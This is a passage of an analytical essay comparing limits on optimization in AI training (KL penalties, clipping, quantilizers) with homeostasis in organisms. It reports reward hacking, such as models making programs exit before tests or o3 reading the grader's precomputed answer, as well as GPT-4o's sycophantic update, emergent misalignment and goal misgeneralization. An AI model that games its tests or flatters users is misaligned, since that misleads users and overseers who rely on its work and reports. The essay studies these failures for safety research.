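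Replacing the reference model weakens the penalty further, because the divergence starts again from zero at the model's new position. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in an idealized case, t rounds of training, each starting from a new reference model, lead to the same policy as one round with the coefficient divided by t. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds. If each round had reached its optimum, the effective coefficient would have been about 0.00004.

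DeepSeek also used KL divergence for nearly the opposite purpose in its next generation of models, to pull a model towards others that had already been through reward training rather than to keep it close to its starting point. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then combined more than ten of them into one model by minimizing its KL divergence from them.

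### Other limits in use

Most of these systems also clip their updates. Once a round of training has raised a token's probability by more than a set fraction, the method stops pushing it higher until the next round. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the KL penalty has little effect because clipping already keeps each version of the model close to the previous one.

Clipping doesn't keep a model close to its base policy. Under *DAPO*'s upper limit of a 28% increase per round, a token with a probability of one in a million can reach 1% in about 38 rounds. The limit in the first stage of *DeepSeek-R1* allowed an elevenfold increase per round, so four rounds would be enough. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a tighter limit can hurt performance and a looser one can make training unstable, so this setting has an optimum too.

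Some developers stop early when they train on preferences, and *Olmo 3* reports that doing so is important. In reinforcement learning, however, its developers kept training their largest model after its release, from 750 steps to 2,300, and stopped for lack of computing power while performance was still improving. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using checkable rewards throughout a stage of 1,700 steps, but rewards from preference models only in the last 400, because longer training on them may lead to reward hacking. This is probably the clearest case of deliberate mild optimization in these reports, and it applies only to the rewards that the developers trusted less.

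Developers also use best-of-n, usually to make training data. Tang and colleagues had their model write several solutions to each problem, kept the shortest correct one, removed redundant parts and trained the original base model on the results. Choosing one of 16 solutions per problem, for example, would move the policy at most about 1.8 nats from the model that wrote them.

*DAPO* uses something like the tolerance bands Pihlakas recommends, but with only an upper limit. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens receive no length penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows linearly, reaching a full point at 20,480 tokens. The developers had noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition.

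### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI first attributed the problem, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

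The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Bateson's principle describes part of this well. Some agreement makes an assistant pleasant and useful, but too much makes it useless as an adviser. Under a reward that counts approving clicks, however, agreement is a monotone value if users keep clicking. The user trial had the same defect because it also measured whether people liked the answers, so a developer who had used it to decide when to stop optimizing would have had no reason to stop.

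The case is weaker evidence for mild optimization. OpenAI blamed the mixture of rewards, not the strength of the optimization, and published neither the reward weights nor any KL setting. A stronger KL penalty might have reduced the flattery, but nobody outside the company can check. The company's remedies were to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. These changes better measure the true objective but do not limit how hard the company optimizes.

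### Can a checkable answer be gamed?

*Euston* argues, with qualifications, that reasoning models would need no protection from over-optimization if rewards for correct answers had no errors. Its reward depends only on whether the model's final "True" or "False" matches the correct label, so the model cannot raise its reward by flattering a judge. But a guess is right about half the time, and unsound reasoning that reaches the correct answer gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

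In other reports, qualities that the check didn't measure got worse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned rewards only for correct answers in the right format, and its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. In the first stage of Tang and colleagues' training, the model's solutions filled up with redundant steps and circular logic, partly because the training method gave longer answers more weight. Neither model cheated. Their developers also wanted readable reasoning, but the reward covered only the answers.

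Programming tests are easier to cheat on, because the model's code often runs alongside the software that grades it. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a reasoning model had learned during training to make its programs quit before the tests ran, which the grader counted as a pass. Three months later METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3. In one test, instead of writing a faster program as it was supposed to, o3 found and returned the correct answer that the grading software had already computed.

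A passed test is still a proxy, although often a better one than a reward model's score. Developers can close loopholes in a test as they find them. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, for example, generated artificial tasks and barred the solution programs from reading the database directly, so they had to use the intended tools. A limit that keeps a model close to the behaviour of honest programmers could help with loopholes that nobody has found, since honest programmers seldom tamper with a grader. However, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 would barely discourage tampering.

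Many tasks have no checkable answer. About a fifth of the prompts in *Olmo 3*'s reinforcement learning were general chat, and another language model scored the replies. The developers dropped the KL penalty for these prompts too, so the argument from checkable answers does not cover this part of the training. They report that removing the penalty did not cause over-optimization. The smaller model's score on one chat test rose slightly during this stage, from 50.6 to 52.1, but a language model also judges that test and could miss the same flaws as the judge used in training.

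### The price of restraint

Limits on optimization reduce performance most on problems that the base model almost never solves. Tang and colleagues point out that their base model rarely wrote step-by-step derivations, so training had to make very unlikely text much more common, an increase that a quantilizer would limit.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, about a factor of five. If the base model had solved every problem 15.6% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 and a perfect proxy for ranking answers could have achieved nearly the same gain. But a quantilizer would still seldom solve problems that the base model almost never solves. No developer is known to have released a system designed as a quantilizer, so nobody has measured the effect of this limitation in a product.

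How much a KL penalty reduces performance is also uncertain, because developers change many things at once. *DAPO* reports that its techniques raised a model's AIME score from 30% to 50%, and lists the score after adding each one, but the list has no entry for removing the penalty. Tang and colleagues removed their KL penalty when they also changed the starting model and how they averaged over tokens.

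Some of the apparent benefit of dropping the penalty may come from the penalty having been badly implemented. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares several implementations on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. A common version, which matches the formula in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives a biased training signal and did worse than every unbiased version. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the bias but still reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. The penalty therefore probably does reduce performance in mathematics, though the early comparisons may have exaggerated the effect.

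It may also be small compared with other sources of progress. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports using a standard optimization method and attributes essentially all of the model's improvement from this phase of training to better data and practice environments. It is unknown whether the same is true of the leading closed models, because their developers publish few training settings. *DAPO* states that even the published accounts of leading reasoning models leave out key details.

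Competition favours weak limits even if they add only a little capability. Test scores are public at release, and *DAPO* advertises that its method beat an earlier DeepSeek result by three points in half as many training steps. Customers can't see how strong a penalty was, and the harm from weakening it may appear late or fall on other people. A company that restrains its models therefore bears the whole loss in performance, while its rivals can take its customers.

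This pressure is weaker when users notice the damage. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, and DeepSeek added a reward for reasoning in a single language even though this slightly reduced R1's performance. A company has less reason to limit optimization when a model games its tests, because the gaming looks like a better score until someone examines it closely.

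## Where organisms and trained AI systems differ

AI developers have tended to keep limits on optimization where they helped and drop them where they got in the way. For biology to give developers a further reason to keep these limits, AI systems must share whatever makes limits good for organisms.

### How to judge an analogy

Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among segments. For example, two swans that match a third in colour also match each other, and the same is true of segments and length. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that equal segments do too, because this resemblance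 has nothing to do with why swans gather.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed conditions that rule out such arguments. In the familiar case, the known similarities must be causally connected to the feature being inferred in the new case, and the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid, but by Hesse's standard the analogy failed when they found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

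The philosopher Paul Bartha later loosened these conditions, partly because they exclude good arguments in mathematics. Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that among boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha would count a difference between rectangles and boxes against this analogy only if it meant that a step in the proof about rectangles could not have a counterpart in three dimensions.

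By this standard, a shared formula does not make the over-optimization curve a good analogue of the nutrient curve, because the two curves bend for different reasons.

Bartha's test therefore has to start with why limits are good for an animal. Keeping blood sugar within limits benefits an animal because a large excess damages it. Its body detects and corrects the excess, and animals whose bodies did this badly left fewer descendants. An AI system might not be damaged by an excess, might not detect and correct it, or might not have been selected for doing so.

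### Where the limit comes from

Natural selection set the normal range for blood sugar over a very long time, as organisms with worse ranges died. A designer who picks q for a quantilizer, or β for a KL penalty, has at best a few experiments to guide the choice.

Suppose a setting causes a disaster in one run out of 10,000. A developer who tries it 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. In a population of 10,000 animals, a danger that kills one animal in 10,000 would cause about 1,000 deaths over 1,000 generations. Natural selection acts only weakly against such rare deaths, but those deaths have at least occurred. This difference counts against the analogy, because an animal's limits deserve more trust than a designer's guess.

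Developers do discard settings that work badly, which is a kind of selection. But they mostly judge settings by test scores available within weeks, so they will keep a setting that raises scores now and causes harm years later. Evolution can likewise preserve a trait that harms the organism, such as the century plant's fatal flowering, because it favours whatever leaves the most descendants.

### Many circuits and one score

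Several circuits regulate an animal's blood sugar, including hunger, insulin and the kidneys, so the failure of one may not kill it immediately. An animal also can't make up for dangerously low blood sugar by having an excellent body temperature. AI training usually combines everything into one number, which lets a high score on one goal make up for a low score on another. If a developer adds a score for honesty to a score for pleasing the user, an answer that scores 1 for honesty and 9 for pleasing gets the same total as one that scores 5 on each.

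AI systems therefore lack the structure that protects organisms. This weakens the analogy between the two, but it is also a reason to worry more about AI systems, because they have fewer internal safeguards. It suggests adding separate checks that a high score elsewhere can't override, rather than optimizing less. OpenAI committed to such a check after releasing and withdrawing its flattering update, when it decided that concerns about behaviour should block future releases even if the metrics are good.

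### Who bears the harm

An animal that eats too much suffers for it. But when an AI system trades shares so aggressively that the market crashes, other people lose their savings, and the system's score may go up.

The nutrient curve shows how much it matters who bears the harm. Its benefit was 10x − x²/2 and its harm x²/2, so an animal that bears all the harm does best at x = 5, where the net value (benefit minus all harm) is 25. If all the harm falls on others, whoever chooses the dose keeps gaining until x = 10, where the net value is zero. If half the harm falls on others, the chooser stops at about 6.7, where the net value is 22.2.

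This may be the most damaging difference, because it removes the signal that self-regulation depends on. Biology also offers little reassurance about harm to others, because evolved limits protect the organism that has them and sometimes its relatives. Locusts, for example, regulate their intake of protein and carbohydrate with some precision, but this does not protect the farmers whose crops they eat.

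Developers can supply part of the missing signal by lowering the score for harm to others, but only for harms they can measure. Customers supply some too, since a company may lose money when its product annoys them. Competition works against this when the harm falls on non-customers.

### New conditions

Organisms' limits also fail when conditions change. Humans inherited an appetite that suited ancestors who often lacked food, and where sugar and fat are cheap, it leads many people to overeat.

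Organisms and AI systems are alike in this respect, but the similarity does not help the case for mild optimization. A quantilizer's guarantee is relative to its base distribution, which is drawn from a record of past conditions. For example, many traders sell when prices drop by 5%. That habit may be harmless in a calm market with a variety of traders, but it could deepen a crash if a million copies of one system have it, even though each copy would be behaving just as people always have.

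### What a trained system optimizes

So far the comparison has treated an AI system as something that pursues its training score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes. A designer searches for a bottle cap shape that keeps water in, but the cap itself does no searching. A trained network may be like the cap, a set of learned responses that happened to score well. It may also be a learned optimizer, which searches through possible plans for those that do best by its own standard. Training selects that standard only indirectly, through the behaviour the standard produces.

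If developers train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red, the agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Either goal will work equally well in those mazes. In a building with blue doors and red fire extinguishers, an agent that learned to seek red things will go skilfully to the extinguishers. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent remains skilful in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

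A KL penalty during training cannot prevent this. In the training mazes, the two agents make the same moves, so they earn the same reward, diverge equally from the base policy, and score the same on the penalized objective at every value of β. A model that has changed little on its training data has probably changed little elsewhere too, but the penalty doesn't guarantee it. A gently trained system could in principle optimize hard for the wrong goal because, as Hubinger and colleagues warn, the safety properties of a training process may not transfer to an optimizer that the process creates.

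Something similar to the red doors has happened in a language model. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate for every question, yet the model learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness.

Accepting a slightly lower score in training can even make this problem worse. Suppose an agent is rewarded for collecting a coin, which lies at the end of 99 of a game's 100 levels and somewhere else in the other one. An agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end earns 99% of the highest possible average reward, so a developer who settles for 99% can't rule it out. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that goal misgeneralization is possible when training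 approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it minimizes worst-case regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. In the level where the coin is elsewhere, the agent that runs to the end gets no reward, so its regret is as large as possible. In experiments with small grid worlds, regret-based training methods were more robust than the standard method, although they didn't always find the policy that the theory calls for.

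Limits applied while a system is in use avoid part of this difficulty. If a system picks the best of ten draws from its base policy each time it acts, no action is more than ten times as likely as under the base policy, even in the building with blue doors. A quantilizer or best-of-n applied to every decision is also closer to homeostasis, which operates throughout an animal's life, than a penalty that ends with training is. The protection still depends on the base policy behaving well in the new building.

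### When learned optimizers are likely

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would produce an optimizer. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a system that does x bits of its own searching on each task, and divide the rest among N kinds of task that each need a different strategy. The optimization applied to each task is then

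(P − f(x))/N + x

A general ability to search is useful when tasks are too varied to prepare for one by one. Suppose that P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two kinds of task, the best x is 1, and nearly all the training effort goes into ready-made habits. With ten kinds, the best x is 5. With 20, it is 10, and all the effort goes into the system's ability to search.

By this reasoning, training one model on a huge range of tasks favours learned optimizers, while training many models on narrow tasks discourages them. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that penalizing the time a system takes would favour habits over search. They wrote in 2019 that existing systems certainly did not contain dangerous learned optimizers. Today's reasoning models clearly search in some sense, since they try several approaches before answering. It is less clear that they search to pursue one stable goal, and the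 worry applies only if they do.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes the habits of a system trained by reinforcement learning but does not usually make the system want reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts a plate in the rack. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, such as recognizing plates and gripping them by the edge. Nothing in this process requires the robot to represent the reward, let alone to prefer it to a tidy kitchen.

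If Turner is right, training with a reward that rises without limit need not produce a system that seeks unlimited reward, and step 3 of the argument from Bateson describes the training but not the trained system. The system may still have bad habits. For example, a robot that got its rewards by hiding dirty plates would keep hiding them.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?* records a disagreement between Turner and the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The answer must depend partly on the algorithm. A program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one is built to pursue reward. Language models are a harder case, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen a thought such as "the grader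 will like this" if it leads to high scores.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They expected reinforcement learning to be the main cause of reward-seeking, since attending to the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward. Their test uses invented documents to teach a model the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as users or the law, and then measures which preferences the model follows. They applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. If they are right, later versions should be more sensitive to what they have been taught about the grader. Earlier work on the same run had found that the model reasoned about its grader more as training went on.

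The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3 before and after its training on checkable answers, and the effect did not replicate. Olmo 3's developers had dropped the KL penalty, so reinforcement learning without that penalty is evidently not enough to make a model a reward seeker by this test. The two models differ in too many other ways for us to tell from this comparison what would be enough.

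### Narrow lessons with wide effects

Training can also change behaviour that the score did not measure. Researchers found that language models trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, behaving badly in conversations unrelated to programming. They call this emergent misalignment. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* relates this effect to its own finding that training on the biased questions also changed models' behaviour on unrelated data, and cites 2025 studies by Betley and colleagues and by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

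*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a persona that the model contained before the harmful training. The persona corresponds to a few directions in the model's internal activity, and training on any of four unrelated subjects used the same ones. The researchers then removed or added those directions.

| Intervention | Rate of broad misalignment |
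|---|---|
| Harmful training only | 27.7% |
| Directions removed from the model's activity during training | 0.0% |
| Directions removed from the updates to its weights | 26.6% |
| Directions added to a model without harmful training | Up to 45.4% |

In this respect, a network does resemble the coupled systems Bateson described, in which pushing one variable moves others that seem unconnected. This supports step 2 of the argument, that pushing one variable can damage the whole system.

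The finding that training on insecure code can cause broad misalignment gives less support to step 4, that developers should limit how hard they optimize. In the original experiments, the misalignment largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a computer security course. The training was much the same, so the difference came from what the code implied about its author. Spreading a fixed amount of harmful data over more subjects made the misalignment worse, so the total amount of harmful data was not decisive either.

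A KL penalty might not help much, because adopting a persona that the model already has adds little to the penalty. Suppose the original model takes on the harmful persona in one conversation out of 1,000 and the new model does so every time. The divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats per conversation. With the coefficient of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1, the penalty would be about 0.007 points, compared with a reward of one point for a correct answer. Nobody knows the true frequency of the persona, but even if it were one in a million, the penalty would only double.

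Developers seem to have made progress against cheating by other means. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The lower rate alone does not show whether the models' goals have changed or developers have closed the loopholes that used to reward cheating. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method that could help separate such causes by measuring how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more common.

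### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection is a maximizing process, yet it produced animals that keep their blood sugar within limits and back away from a fire that is too hot. This is encouraging for someone who fears that training on a score must produce a relentless maximizer.

Organisms became moderate because excess killed them or left them with fewer offspring, not because selection was weak. Every such loss affected selection, whether or not anyone had thought to list it. This is a problem for the argument from Bateson, because the precedent favours a score that reflects the harm over a gentler search for a high score. Developers who can't build such a score still have a reason to search gently, but it comes from Taylor's theorem and the over-optimization experiments, not from evolution.

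Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to make nearly the opposite point. Selection favours genes that spread, yet it produced people who care about other things and sometimes decide not to have children. For them, this illustrates that a learned optimizer's goal can differ from the goal of the process that made it, though they add that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

Pope (2023) concluded in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution is no guide to AI training. Evolution changes genes, and genes build a brain that then learns for a lifetime. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one per generation. Death erases most of what the brain learned. AI developers instead directly adjust the network that acts, and they keep the changes.

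Pope also treats ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs with different data, because a modern person learns from birth in the modern world. This rejects the usual reading, in which humans were trained in one environment and then released into another, like the agent that meets its first blue door. On Pope's view, the difference between ancient and modern behaviour is not evidence of how one trained system behaves in a new setting. Appetite partly fits this account. People learn to love ice cream by eating it, but the inherited taste for sugar and fat that makes it rewarding came from older conditions.

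Pope's reasoning, like Bartha's test, depends on whether the mechanism behind a result exists in the new case. It seems right about forecasts, although a single example can still prove that something is possible. By the same reasoning, if evolution is no evidence that AI systems will end up with the wrong goals, it is also no evidence that they will end up moderate.

Pope considers learning within a lifetime a much better comparison to AI training. Keramati and Gutkin model this kind of learning in a hungry animal, which behaves moderately because its reward stops rising once a need has been met. Their model supports giving AI systems rewards with a target level, but it has little bearing on quantilizers or KL penalties, which leave the reward unchanged.

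### The method closest to an organism

Like living things, a quantilizer has limits that rest on a record of survival. Suppose traders have made a million decisions of some kind without causing a crash. If each decision carried the same independent risk, that risk is probably below three in a million, since a higher risk would have had a more than 95% chance of causing at least one crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise the risk at most tenfold, to 30 in a million. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance of a crash is then at most about 26%, compared with 3% for the traders.

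The calculation shows that a record of safe decisions is valuable, but that selection quickly reduces its value. Even a million safe decisions can't ensure that a quantilizer is safe if it makes many decisions. The record also has to come from the people themselves, not from a model that imitates them.

A quantilizer does not correct itself. If its trades begin to destabilize the market, it keeps sampling from the same top tenth of actions, whereas an animal that is getting too hot starts to sweat. A KL penalty with a fixed coefficient has the same defect and also lacks the quantilizer's limit on single actions. The penalty per nat of divergence stays the same whether the divergence so far has done good or harm.

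Some developers adjust the coefficient during training to hold the divergence near a target, which looks more like homeostasis. But they are holding steady the distance from the base policy, and nobody's health depends on that. Kwa and colleagues also worried most about this version, because a system can make its rare hacks more extreme while the divergence stays near its target, much as aspirin can keep a patient's temperature normal while an infection spreads.

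An objective with target levels resembles homeostasis most closely in form. But its targets have no track record unless somebody supplies one, and the language models in *BioBlue* did not reliably keep to the targets they were given.

An automatic insulin pump has nearly every link. A sensor measures the patient's glucose every few minutes, the pump responds, and the target range is based on decades of medical experience. A wrong dose harms the patient rather than the pump, but the harm shows up in the sensor readings the pump receives. For a general assistant that writes code and gives advice to millions of people, no instrument measures most of the harm it might do, and no one knows the healthy range.
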